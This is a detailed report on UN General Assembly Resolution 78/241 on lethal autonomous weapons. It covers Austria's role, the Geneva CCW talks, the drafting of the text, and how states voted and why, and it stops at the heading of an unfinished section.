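# UN General Assembly Resolution 78/241 on Lethal Autonomous Weapons, and Austria's Part in It

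## Why Austria took autonomous weapons to the General Assembly

Resolution 78/241, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, is the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. Austria tabled it with a group of states from several regions, and the Assembly adopted it on 22 December 2023. Member states used the resolution to ask the UN Secretary-General to collect the views of governments and other bodies and write a report on those views, but they did not set rules for the weapons in it.

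An autonomous weapons system (AWS) is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, uses sensor data to select targets and apply force to them without a further human decision. The Israeli Harpy, a drone already in service in the 1990s, is a simple example. Its crew launches it towards an area, where it circles until its sensor detects the right kind of radar signal, then dives onto the radar and explodes. The crew knows roughly where the drone will strike and what sort of object it will hit, but does not choose the particular radar or the moment. The international campaign Stop Killer Robots treated this as the defining feature of such weapons in *UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023). They do not need artificial intelligence, though AI makes possible more complex systems whose behaviour is harder to predict.

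Diplomats use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS) more often than "autonomous weapons systems" (AWS). LAWS comes from the older talks in Geneva and appears in the resolution's title. States have not agreed on a legal definition of either term, and some hold that LAWS is narrower than AWS. In the views it later sent to the Secretary-General, Austria (2024) rejected the word "lethal", arguing that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, protects civilians against injury as well as death.

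### The talks in Geneva

By 2023 states had discussed these weapons for nine years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The CCW is a framework treaty whose prohibitions are in protocols that each state joins separately, so a rule on autonomous weapons would take the form of a new protocol. The parties held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Despite its name, the group is open to any CCW party, and other states and organisations can observe.

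States in the CCW make all decisions by consensus. A 2005 UN legal opinion, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), defined consensus as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". One objection is therefore enough to block a protocol, the group's report, the next year's mandate, or the week's agenda.

The talks did produce a list of 11 guiding principles, which the parties adopted in November 2019. They affirmed, among other things, that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. Progress was slow even then. Article 36 (2019), a British organisation that works on weapons law, pointed out that the final list added one paragraph to the previous year's draft. In the last principle, the parties called the CCW "an appropriate framework" for the subject (GGE on LAWS, 2019). Human Rights Watch later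 used the word "an" to argue that the CCW need not be the only appropriate framework.

At the CCW's review conference in December 2021, the Non-Aligned Movement, on behalf of more than 100 states, asked for a legally binding instrument, and Austria asked for urgent negotiations on prohibitions. Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed a binding protocol. The conference ended with a mandate to consider proposals and work out "possible measures" by consensus.

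The March 2022 session was worse. Russian delegates could not travel to Geneva, ostensibly because of sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia refused to let the group adopt its agenda. According to Human Rights Watch, the group spent two of the five days on that dispute and the other three in informal talks behind closed doors. In July most states wanted the group to meet for 20 days in 2023, but Russia and a few others objected. The UN disarmament office's calendar for 2023 shows two five-day sessions (UNODA, 2023).

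The second of those sessions ended in the early hours of 20 May 2023, after Russia had insisted that observer states, international organisations and campaigners leave the room. The group's main conclusion was that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law. Article 36 called this circular in *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023), which seems right, because using such weapons was already unlawful. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which acts as guardian of humanitarian law, viewed the group's report more favourably. ICRC (2023) saw the report's non-binding prohibitions and limits as a possible basis for new rules, provided that states made them much more specific.

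By autumn 2023, the CCW's parties had agreed that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, that humans are responsible for the use of force, and that weapons unable to comply with the law must not be used. They had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is, how much human control the law requires, or whether a new treaty was needed. The group also had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the 128 parties again failed to agree on such a mandate in November 2026.

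### Three possible forums

Austria could keep to the CCW, help to start a treaty process outside the UN, or go to the General Assembly.

Keeping to the CCW had one large advantage because the major military powers belong to it, including those building autonomous weapons. A protocol agreed in Geneva would therefore have their consent and bind those that ratified it. The drawback was that any one of them could block the protocol.

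The Mine Ban Treaty was the model for a process outside the UN. In October 1996, after the CCW had produced only a weak protocol on landmines, the Canadian foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy challenged governments at a conference in Ottawa to return by the end of 1997 and sign a ban. In December 1997, 121 states signed. Any government could observe the final negotiations, but only those that had signed a declaration in favour of a treaty could participate fully, and a two-thirds majority could decide matters of substance. A group led by Norway produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions in much the same way between February 2007 and May 2008. Both treaties are legally binding on the states that join them, but China, Russia and the United States have joined neither.

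Human Rights Watch wanted states to leave the CCW track for a process of this kind or for one started by the General Assembly. To the objection that major powers would stay away, it replied that a strong treaty stigmatises a weapon even for states outside it, and that two-thirds of the producers and users of cluster munitions had joined the talks on them. The comparison with earlier bans is weaker in one respect, because landmines had been maiming people in Afghanistan, Angola and Cambodia for years, and survivors argued for the ban inside and outside the conference hall. Autonomous weapons were still arriving, and only a few armies had them. A treaty without those armies would at first bind mainly states that had no such weapons to give up. How much that matters depends on how fast the weapons spread. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat who led on the subject, told an Asian security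 meeting that he expects them to be cheap and to proliferate easily (Kmentt 2026, *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*). If he is right, the treaty would soon restrain states that could otherwise acquire them.

The General Assembly includes all 193 UN members, more than 65 of which were outside the CCW. Most drafts pass with a majority of those voting yes or no, though questions that the UN Charter classes as important need two-thirds, and no state has a veto. States can accept such an easy rule because the votes have little legal effect. Under the Charter, the Assembly can make recommendations on disarmament but cannot legislate for its members, so a state that loses a vote keeps the same obligations as before. A state takes on the duties of a treaty only by joining it.

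Within the UN, though, a majority of the Assembly can put a subject on next year's agenda and instruct the Secretary-General to write a report, and no single state can stop it by objecting. A majority can also open treaty negotiations. In 2016, 123 states voted to convene a conference to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states did not attend, and the conference adopted a treaty in 2017 with one vote against and one abstention.

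Taking the issue to the General Assembly in New York carried a risk for the CCW talks in Geneva. According to Human Rights Watch, some CCW parties had said privately that they feared appearing to interfere with a process in which they had long demanded progress. Russia made that charge openly in autumn 2023 in the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. The United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) records that the Russian delegate said the Austrian draft sought to undermine what states had created under the CCW.

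Austria has always said that the forums complement each other. Kmentt gave two main reasons for using the Assembly. First, many states are not party to the CCW or lack the staff to follow it in Geneva, although the weapons will affect them too. Second, the expert group concentrates on humanitarian law, which leaves out proliferation, the danger of escalation, human rights law and international criminal law. Kmentt did not list the consensus rule, but Andreas Bilgeri, a colleague at Austria's mission in Geneva, criticized it in Ethik und Militär's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024). He called consensus a main obstacle to the CCW's work because it lets a small number of states prevent progress. Austria's diplomats may have led with participation and scope because they could put those arguments to any government, including those that like the consensus rule.

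### The ministry and its method

A few diplomats in Austria's Federal Ministry for European and International Affairs did the work, under Foreign Minister Alexander Schallenberg. Kmentt directed the ministry's Disarmament, Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Department. The programme in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) lists Gallhofer as deputy director and Wörgötter as head of the unit for conventional weapons. Bilgeri was on the team behind the resolution.

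Austria's declared aim was a two-tier treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In its 2024 submission, Austria proposed to prohibit systems whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control, and systems that select and engage people as targets in ways that violate human dignity. All other autonomous weapons would be lawful under conditions that secure meaningful human control, such as limits on a system's operating time, area and types of target. The submission called 2026 an appropriate target date. The ministry was less particular about the forum. When a reporter asked in 2024 whether Austria was preparing a process like the one on landmines, Kmentt replied that the discussions must urgently lead to negotiations "in whatever format", as heise online's *More speed required in regulating autonomous weapons systems* reported.

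Austria had experience with all the formats. It had belonged to the core groups of states behind the Mine Ban Treaty, the Convention on Cluster Munitions and the nuclear ban treaty, and Vienna had hosted a conference in the lead-up to each. Kmentt was one of the architects of the nuclear ban. In that case, conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear weapons do to people came first, followed by a pledge that 127 states backed, and then the votes in the General Assembly. By the time the sponsors asked for a vote, they knew roughly how many states supported them.

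### From the joint statement to the joint appeal

On 21 October 2022, 70 states signed a *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) in the First Committee. Austria coordinated the statement and Kmentt delivered it, according to *U.S. Joins Call for Limits on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Kimball, 2022). The United States and the United Kingdom signed, ten months after opposing a binding protocol in Geneva, but China, India, Israel and Russia did not.

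The joint statement's broad wording explains how so many states could agree to it. The signatories called for "appropriate rules and measures", which they used to cover anything from good practices to constraints, and did not use the words "legally binding". Governments differ on whether to speak of human control over weapons, human judgement or human involvement, and the statement includes all three. In *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons*, Article 36 considered the politics around the text more significant than its details, which seems right. The signatories did, however, describe the two-tier approach as a point of convergence, ask the Secretary-General to stay engaged, and urge all UN members, together with the CCW parties, to intensify their work. This made a role for the Assembly possible, but the signatories had not yet asked it for anything. They also still supported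 the work in Geneva, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States backed the expert group there in their own speeches that month.

Several conferences followed in 2023. The Netherlands and the Republic of Korea held a summit on military AI in general on 15 and 16 February. A week later Costa Rica hosted a regional meeting on autonomous weapons, where 33 Latin American and Caribbean states agreed a communiqué in favour of urgent treaty negotiations. Luxembourg held a conference in April and Trinidad and Tobago another in September. These meetings involved governments that had played little part in Geneva, and they gave treaty supporters statements to sign. By September, Stop Killer Robots counted 100 states in favour of new international law, though a government could be counted without committing to any particular text or forum.

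Meanwhile the Secretary-General, António Guterres, had taken up the request from the 70 states. In July 2023 he published *A New Agenda for Peace*, a set of proposals on international security, in which he urged states to conclude a treaty by 2026 that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. WILPF UK's *5 Reasons Why a Resolution at the UNGA is Vital for Progress* (2023), a campaign briefing, argued for the Austrian draft on the grounds that it would give every state a way to respond to his call.

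On 5 October, less than a month before the First Committee was due to vote, Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), issued a joint appeal with the same deadline. The ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General* is close to Austria's position. They asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict, such as those controlled by machine-learning algorithms. For all other autonomous weapons, they wanted limits on place, duration, targets and scale of force, with a human able to step in and switch the system off. They repeated the appeal in August 2026, the year of the deadline, when they were still asking for negotiations to begin (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

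By then, Austria was already consulting other governments on its resolution. At a first meeting in Geneva on 20 September 2023, the Austrian ambassador, Schweitzer, argued that technology was advancing faster than the talks and that a resolution would give them new impetus, according to the campaign's *UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons Systems Gives States Historic Opportunity* (2023). Austria proposed a report from the Secretary-General, with no call for negotiations, which was much more modest than what Guterres and Spoljaric were about to demand.

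## What the text says and how it was drafted

Austria already had ten co-sponsors when it consulted other governments in Geneva on 20 September 2023: Belgium, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka and Switzerland. Stop Killer Robots expected further talks in New York during the First Committee's session, which opened on 2 October. The committee's secretary said in the UN General Assembly First Committee's *28th meeting* (2023) that Austria submitted the draft, A/C.1/78/L.56 (L.56 for short), on 11 October. The UN General Assembly's library record gives the document's date as 12 October, so the UN probably issued the draft a day after receiving it.

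Three weeks is a short time to settle a text, but Austria had done much of the work beforehand. The Ploughshares Monitor's *A first-ever resolution on autonomous weapons* (2023) credits Austria with years of study and many consultations with governments and civil society.

Negotiations over the wording ended before the draft became public. The committee voted on L.56 without revision, and the French text of the draft, the UN General Assembly's *Systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes* (2023), matches the adopted resolution paragraph by paragraph. Sponsors circulate earlier drafts informally, without a UN document number, so the evidence for what changed comes from people who saw those drafts or heard about them.

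The clearest evidence that the draft was amended comes from Türkiye, whose delegate told the UN General Assembly First Committee after the vote that the country appreciated "the amendments made to the draft resolution to emphasize the role of the CCW". The delegate did not identify the amendments. They were most likely made to the fifth preambular paragraph, which praises the expert group in Geneva, and the first operative paragraph, which names the group as the main forum for dealing with the problem.

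A second possible change is that the Secretary-General's report was reduced from advice to a summary of views. In September, Stop Killer Robots expected a report "on the way forward", and in its *5 Reasons* briefing the campaign expected him to ask governments and others for their views on recommendations. In the final text, states request a report "reflecting the full range of views received". "On the way forward" may have been the campaign's own gloss from the start, since it was still promising such a report on 14 October, after Austria had tabled the final wording, in an article in WILPF's *First Committee Monitor* (2023). If the request did change, the change was important. Guterres was already calling for a treaty by 2026, so a report on the way forward would probably have recommended one, whereas a report on all views must include the view that no treaty is needed.

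### The sponsors

L.56 listed 27 states as sponsors, including Austria, and 16 more joined before the committee voted. Human Rights Watch (2024) counts 42 co-sponsors besides Austria, which also makes 43.

| Region | On the original document | Added later |
|---|---|---|
| Europe (23) | Austria, Belgium, Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Malta, Netherlands, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland | Bulgaria, Cyprus, Czechia, Denmark, Moldova, Montenegro, Slovenia |
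| Latin America and the Caribbean (11) | Costa Rica, Ecuador, Mexico, Trinidad and Tobago | Antigua and Barbuda, Bahamas, Barbados, Belize, Dominican Republic, Guatemala, Honduras |
| Asia (4) | Kazakhstan, Philippines, Sri Lanka | Maldives |
| Pacific (3) | Kiribati, New Zealand | Fiji |
| Africa (2) | Cabo Verde, Sierra Leone | |

Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) describes the sponsors as a cross-regional group, but more than half were European. Only two were African, and none were Arab states. Kiribati, which is outside the CCW, illustrates Austria's argument about participation. That October, it used the First Committee to call for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or designed to target people.

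None of the five permanent members of the Security Council sponsored the draft, L.56, and neither did India, Iran, Israel or Türkiye, which Human Rights Watch lists with China as investing heavily in military AI and autonomous weapons. The United States and the United Kingdom had signed Austria's joint statement a year earlier. In March 2023 they joined Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland and the Republic of Korea in proposing draft articles in Geneva on how existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons. None of the seven countries behind that proposal sponsored L.56.

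Not all the sponsors wanted to move the subject to New York. On 23 October the European Union called the CCW "the relevant forum" and said it expected results there, according to the UN General Assembly First Committee's *18th meeting* (2023). Twenty of the 43 sponsors were EU members or had aligned themselves with that statement. Austria therefore needed favourable language about the Geneva talks to satisfy its own co-sponsors as well as sceptics such as Türkiye.

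### The nine preambular paragraphs

Preambular paragraphs create no duties, but diplomats negotiate them closely because later resolutions tend to copy them.

States first affirm that international law, including the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons systems. Both governments that consider existing law sufficient and governments that want a treaty could accept this, because it leaves open whether existing law is enough. The reference to human rights law was more delicate because that law also governs policing and the use of force outside armed conflict.

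In the second paragraph, states recognise that new technologies hold "great promise" for human welfare and could help to protect civilians in conflict "in certain circumstances". In the third, they acknowledge that military uses of AI and autonomy also raise "serious challenges and concerns" from humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical perspectives. The sponsors took this list of perspectives from the 2022 joint statement, which 70 governments had already accepted.

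In the fourth paragraph, states express concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict, and the spread of the weapons, including to armed groups. The sponsors hedged these claims, referring to "possible" consequences and the "risk" of an arms race, but they included the security questions that Kmentt wanted states to discuss.

Russia's delegate complained that the draft dwelt on risks and ignored the view that autonomous weapons can make fewer errors than human operators and help against terrorists and mines. The complaint has some basis, since the only paragraph on benefits is about new technologies in general, not autonomous weapons specifically. But Russia's claim about errors is also open to question, because whether autonomous weapons make fewer errors depends on the weapon, the target and the surroundings.

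In the fifth paragraph, states welcome the "ongoing and valuable work" of the expert group in Geneva, underline its "significant progress" and mention the "various proposals presented". This praise is hard to reconcile with the Austrian ambassador's argument that technology was outrunning the talks, and Egypt, which supported every paragraph, called the group's progress "quite minimal". But the praise conceded little, and it made it easier for governments attached to the CCW to vote yes. The mention of proposals was also broad enough to cover both binding and voluntary rules. The United States counted more than 15 proposals in two years, including some of each kind.

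The second paragraph, on benefits, and the fifth, on the expert group, were the only two in the draft on which no state requested a separate vote.

The other four preambular paragraphs connect the resolution to work outside the CCW. In the sixth, states note that the UN Human Rights Council adopted a resolution on new military technologies by consensus in October 2022. Noting a resolution commits nobody to its content, but Iran still considered human rights out of place in a First Committee text.

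The seventh acknowledges the four conferences of 2023. All the host states sponsored L.56 except the Republic of Korea, which co-organised the summit in the Netherlands. The sponsors named the meetings but not their conclusions, so a government could acknowledge the Costa Rican conference without endorsing the treaty that participants there had demanded. Iran objected that one of the events had deliberately excluded some UN members, and that regional meetings did not belong in a global document.

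In the eighth paragraph, states recognise the contributions of UN bodies, the ICRC, campaigners, academics and industry. This recognition supports the later request for their views and contrasts with the session in May, when Russia insisted that observers leave the room.

The ninth paragraph recognises the Secretary-General's "efforts" in *A New Agenda for Peace* but does not endorse his proposal there for a treaty by 2026. The sponsors also did not mention his joint appeal with the ICRC president, issued less than a week before Austria submitted the draft.

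### The four operative paragraphs

The first operative paragraph contains the main compromise between the two forums. In it, states stress the "urgent need" to address the challenges of autonomous weapons, "in particular through" the expert group in Geneva, and to keep improving their understanding of the issues. The wording gives the group priority but leaves room for other forums. Russia could not accept this because it regarded the group as the only proper forum. Poland also preferred the CCW, but found that the draft tied the subject to the expert group "in a satisfactory manner". Campaigners read the sentence differently, and Stop Killer Robots and The Ploughshares Monitor both ended their quotations of it before the words about Geneva.

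States use the second paragraph to ask the Secretary-General for a report. He is to seek the views of UN members and observer states (the Holy See and Palestine) on ways to address the concerns and on "the role of humans in the use of force". The word "role" avoids a choice between human control, judgement and involvement, all of which the 2022 statement had listed. He must then submit a "substantive" report, with the views in an annex, to the Assembly's next session, "for further discussion by Member States". This last phrase leaves any decision to governments. The paragraph does not specify what makes a report "substantive" when it has to reflect every view. The United States wanted a balanced report that looked for opportunities for progress by consensus, which would favour the method used in Geneva.

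The third paragraph extends the invitation to international and regional organisations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry, but on lesser terms. Their views go into the annex in their original language, while the request for a report reflecting the views received is in the paragraph about states. Campaigners had wanted governments and other contributors to inform the report together. They gained an official place to publish their arguments but no assurance that the Secretary-General would discuss them. The arrangement presumably limited translation costs, and the draft already had enough financial consequences for the UN secretariat to issue a statement on them.

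The fourth paragraph puts an item entitled "Lethal autonomous weapons systems" on the provisional agenda for the following year. Austria had tabled L.56 under "General and complete disarmament", which covers many weapons. A separate item gives states a regular occasion to discuss the subject and table another resolution, though it does not oblige them to act. Governments that wanted the issue to stay in Geneva probably disliked this paragraph as much as the report.

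### What the sponsors left out

The resolution does not define an autonomous weapon. States had failed to agree on a definition in Geneva for nine years, and Austria could not have secured agreement in three weeks. A wide definition would have covered weapons already in service, while a narrow one might have covered almost nothing that armies were likely to buy. Leaving the question open let states on both sides support the draft, but it also meant that governments would answer the Secretary-General's request with different weapons in mind. Iran complained that the scope of the draft was unclear, and Türkiye warned that a treaty without an agreed definition might be open to abuse.

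The sponsors also decided early to omit any call for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots told governments in September that the resolution would not explicitly call for a treaty and that states would decide later how to proceed. The United States and Australia both supported L.56 while maintaining that the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument, and they would have found a call to negotiate much harder to accept. After the committee's vote, the campaign regretted that the text did "not go far enough". The Ploughshares Monitor similarly judged that it did not bridge the divide between supporters of binding rules and supporters of voluntary ones. This is fair, but both camps could vote for the text because it left that divide open. The First Committee did not bring negotiations into the text until a 2025 resolution, described in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution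 on autonomous weapons* (2025).

The text also does not prohibit anything. It omits the two-tier approach, which the 70 signatories of 2022 had called a point of convergence and the EU endorsed again that October. It also omits the expert group's modest conclusion in May that states must not use weapons incapable of complying with humanitarian law. The sponsors could have repeated that conclusion at little risk, since every CCW party had accepted it. They may have feared that if the whole Assembly repeated a minimum, it would begin to look like the goal. Opponents of a treaty could later point out that the Assembly had not declared any type of autonomous weapon unacceptable.

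The only date the resolution sets for future work is the Assembly's next session, when the report was due. A deadline for a treaty would have implied a decision to negotiate one, and even the ninth paragraph, which only refers to the Secretary-General's plans, may have gone as far as some states would accept. The Republic of Korea warned in its explanation of vote that "an arbitrary deadline would not be helpful". But the resolution doesn't say how soon the "urgent need" must be met, so states cannot use it to show that the talks are late.

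Austria wanted much more than it put into L.56. In the views it later sent to the Secretary-General, it went beyond the draft by supporting the joint appeal and suggesting that this could be the "Oppenheimer Moment" of the present generation, a reference to the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb.

### The dispute over "lethal"

The resolution is titled "Lethal autonomous weapons systems", but the sponsors wrote "autonomous weapons systems" or "autonomous weapon systems" in the five paragraphs on the law, security risks, outside contributions, the Secretary-General's efforts and the urgent need to act. "Lethal" appears only in the title, the request for views, and the names of the expert group and the agenda item.

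The Harpy drone is plainly an autonomous weapons system, but it is designed to attack radars, not people. Whether it is also a *lethal* one depends on what the word means. If "lethal" means able to kill, the Harpy qualifies, since its explosion can kill the radar's crew. If it means designed to kill people, the Harpy does not qualify, even though its operators have no more control over the particular target than the operators of a similar drone that targets soldiers.

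If a Harpy destroyed an unstaffed radar at a civilian airport, nobody would die, but the strike could be unlawful because humanitarian law also protects civilian objects. If it destroyed an unstaffed military radar during a border crisis, it could start a war, again without killing anyone. The paragraphs on law and security cover both cases because the sponsors left out "lethal" there. The request for views does not clearly cover them. A government that reads "lethal" narrowly could write to the Secretary-General about weapons that target people and leave out the Harpy. In a treaty, the same reading would exempt a large class of weapons, some of which an army might later adapt to other targets.

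The wider term also has a drawback, because it covers the automatic guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles, and few navies would give those up. A government's preference for "lethal" therefore does not, alone, show whether it wants to keep such defences out of the debate or to protect a much larger part of its arsenal.

China's delegate objected on substance, arguing that the draft overlooked "lethal" as a key factor and confused two different concepts, which would make consensus harder. The boundary of the category matters a great deal to China because it supports a ban on fully autonomous weapons once states have agreed on what characterises them. Türkiye objected on procedural grounds, because states had agreed on the term LAWS by consensus and the sponsors had used others. Both had a point about consistency, but keeping "lethal" throughout would not have settled what the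 text covered, since states had never agreed on what LAWS covers either. It would also have narrowed the paragraphs on law and security, and Austria, which rejects the word, had reason to resist that.

The mixture of terms may have been a compromise, with the familiar Geneva term in the title and agenda and the wider one in the statements of principle. The Chinese version, the UN General Assembly's *致命自主武器系统* (2023), has "lethal" in the title but omits it from the first paragraph, as the English original does. The Russian version, the UN General Assembly's *Смертоносные автономные системы вооружений* (2023), uses the word in both places, so delegates who read the draft in Russian saw states affirm that international law applies to *lethal* autonomous weapons systems.

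## How states voted and the reasons they gave

Every UN member can vote on a disarmament draft twice, first in the First Committee, which recommends it, and then in the plenary, which adopts it. The committee approved L.56 on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against. On 22 December the plenary adopted it as Resolution 78/241 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia again voted against. China, Iran, Israel, Madagascar, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained, and 26 states did not vote.

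The second vote came so late because the resolution affected the UN budget. The United Nations reported that the plenary dealt with most of the committee's texts on 4 December but postponed six that had budget implications. Under the Assembly's rules, its budget committee must first consider what such a text will cost. The Secretary-General put the cost of L.56 at $147,400, all of it for conference services, which include documents and translation, according to the United Nations' *Speakers Urge Efficient Financial Management, Avoiding Duplicate Processes*. A similar request for states' views on verifying nuclear disarmament was to cost $60,400.

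### Absences and changed votes

The resolution received 12 fewer yes votes in the plenary than in the First Committee. The roll calls in the United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023) and *50ª sesión plenaria* (2023) show that most of the drop came from states that were absent from the plenary vote.

| From November to December | States |
|---|---|
| Yes to not voting (13) | Bahamas, Belize, Central African Republic, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eswatini, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Malawi, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Samoa, Sierra Leone, Timor-Leste |
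| Yes to abstention (2) | Madagascar, South Sudan |
| Not voting to yes (3) | Gambia, Grenada, Seychelles |
| No to abstention (1) | Niger |

Only Madagascar and South Sudan withdrew their support, and neither had explained its vote in committee. No state switched from yes to no. Several absentees clearly still favoured the text. The Bahamas, Belize and Sierra Leone were co-sponsors, and Timor-Leste told the secretariat afterwards that it had meant to vote yes. Antigua and Barbuda and Fiji, also co-sponsors, missed both votes.

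The date probably explains the absences, since 22 December was the last Friday before Christmas. The four other First Committee drafts voted on that day lost between 8 and 12 yes votes each, according to the United Nations' *First Committee list of draft proposals for the 78th session* (2023). Most of the drafts the plenary voted on in early December gained yes votes, and the annual texts on landmines and cluster munitions gained nine each.

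Niger's change may have been a correction. In November its delegation abstained on all eleven paragraphs that the committee voted on separately, then voted against the draft as a whole. Its abstention in December was consistent with its votes on the paragraphs.

### The eleven separate votes

A state can ask for a separate vote on a paragraph, which is removed if the vote fails. This allows a government to support a text while recording an objection to part of it. The committee's chair announced requests for votes on eleven of the draft's thirteen paragraphs without saying which states had made them. The committee kept all eleven by wide margins, and the plenary also held separate votes, with similar results. The figures below give votes for, against and abstentions.

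| Paragraph | Subject | 1 November | 22 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preambular 1 | International law applies | 148-1-12 | 139-1-12 |
| Preambular 3 | Concerns about military AI and autonomy | 151-0-11 | 139-0-12 |
| Preambular 4 | Arms race and stability | 149-1-13 | 137-1-14 |
| Preambular 6 | Human Rights Council resolution | 148-5-8 | 137-5-9 |
| Preambular 7 | Conferences of 2023 | 147-4-11 | 136-4-12 |
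| Preambular 8 | Contributions from outside governments | 152-0-12 | 140-0-13 |
| Preambular 9 | Secretary-General's efforts | 152-0-13 | 138-0-14 |
| Operative 1 | Urgent need to act, in particular through the GGE | 154-0-12 | 140-0-13 |
| Operative 2 | Secretary-General's report | 150-0-16 | 139-0-14 |
| Operative 3 | Views of civil society and others | 152-3-9 | 139-3-10 |
| Operative 4 | Agenda item for the next session | 154-3-9 | 140-3-10 |
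| Whole text | | 164-5-8 | 152-4-11 |

No state voted against the report, which was the main thing Austria wanted, and even Russia only abstained. Belarus, Mali and Russia voted against two other paragraphs, one inviting civil society and others to contribute and one adding the new agenda item. Russia did not say why it objected to these more than to the report. It may have opposed the agenda item because it gave states a regular place to raise the subject, whereas the report was a single document. Russia's vote against inviting outside contributors is consistent with its treatment of observers in Geneva that May.

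India cast the only vote against the first paragraph, and the paragraph's mention of human rights law seems the most likely reason. India also voted against the paragraph on the Human Rights Council, though its delegate did not mention human rights. The delegate later complained that the draft went beyond *lethal* systems, but India only abstained on three other paragraphs that used the wider term, so that term alone does not explain its vote against this one. India was probably not denying that international law applies to autonomous weapons, because it had accepted the 2019 guiding principles, in which the CCW's parties affirmed that humanitarian law does apply.

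The 12 abstentions on that paragraph are also poor evidence that states doubted that humanitarian law applies to these weapons. Israel, Russia and Türkiye all abstained, and all three told the committee that it does.

The United Arab Emirates and Poland also had unusual voting records. The United Arab Emirates voted for all four operative paragraphs at both stages, then abstained on the text as a whole. Its only reservations in committee were about the paragraphs on military AI, the arms race and the conferences. Poland abstained on three preambular paragraphs, including the one on the Secretary-General's efforts, but voted for the text as a whole.

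### The states that voted no or abstained

Seventeen states, none of them co-sponsors, explained their votes on L.56 in committee. Austria could not, because a main sponsor is not supposed to explain its vote on its own draft. Of the 13 states that voted no or abstained, China, India, Iran, Israel, Russia and Türkiye gave reasons.

Russia's objection went furthest. Its delegate called the expert group in Geneva "the only and best forum" and incorrectly said that the 11 guiding principles had confirmed this. In those principles, the CCW's parties called the convention only "an appropriate framework". Russia also opposed any treaty or moratorium, arguing that existing law fully covers these weapons and needs no updating. Its preference for Geneva clearly fits that position, because it can block a treaty there by objecting.

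China abstained for partly different reasons. Unlike Russia, it does not reject a treaty in principle, and it voted for the paragraph on the challenges of military AI. It complained about the word "lethal" and argued that a new discussion in the Assembly would harm the existing one.

India made similar points but voted no. Its delegate wanted the Geneva group to keep working towards common definitions and said that concepts on which states had not agreed, "such as regional stability", would not help. That objection explains India's vote against the fourth preambular paragraph, which mentions regional stability. The delegate also called parallel mandates a duplication of effort and resources, but did not say whether India wanted a treaty or make clear why it voted no when China, which had much the same complaints, only abstained.

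Israel and Türkiye both considered existing law sufficient. Israel argued that dropping "lethal" would broaden the debate and slow it down. Türkiye described weapons without meaningful human control as undesirable and in conflict with humanitarian law, which is close to what treaty supporters say, but it wanted a code of conduct and confidence-building measures first. It was also concerned that rules might restrict access to sensors, robotics and AI that also have civilian uses.

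Iran objected to the paragraphs on human rights and the conferences but did not complain about a parallel process. It also said the expert group should concentrate on the CCW's own members and not extend its reach.

### The states that voted yes and wanted to stay in Geneva

Australia, Japan, Poland, the Republic of Korea and the United States voted for the draft but insisted on the CCW as the forum, much as Israel did. The United States said it did not support "a parallel process", Australia opposed parallel processes that would damage work in the CCW, and the Republic of Korea wanted the expert group to remain "the central and unique forum". Poland argued that other bodies often lack the technical and diplomatic capacity to deal with the subject.

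These governments could vote yes because they treated the report as a contribution to the talks in Geneva. Japan hoped it would provide "new inputs" to those talks, and Australia thought it could give them "additional impetus". Australia and the United States also asked, in nearly the same words, for a balanced report that included the views of all members and was aimed at progress by consensus. Both wished the sponsors had changed the draft further.

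All five states supported the draft articles of March 2023 on existing humanitarian law. Australia and the United States said that states must finish clarifying that law before they can negotiate a treaty. That order makes some sense, because a treaty that repeated existing duties would add little. But it can also postpone a treaty indefinitely, since states had spent nearly a decade on the subject and neither delegate said when the clarification would be finished.

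South Africa voted for the resolution as a whole because the issue had needed serious attention for years, but abstained in the separate votes on the report in both November and December. Its delegate argued that the CCW's parties had already made their views known and that the report would have "a substantial programme budget implication". The cost argument is weak, given the $147,400 estimate. The argument about known views is fair for the CCW's parties, but it doesn't cover UN members outside the convention. Lesotho and Namibia also abstained on the report in November, then voted for it in December.

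### The states that wanted the Assembly involved

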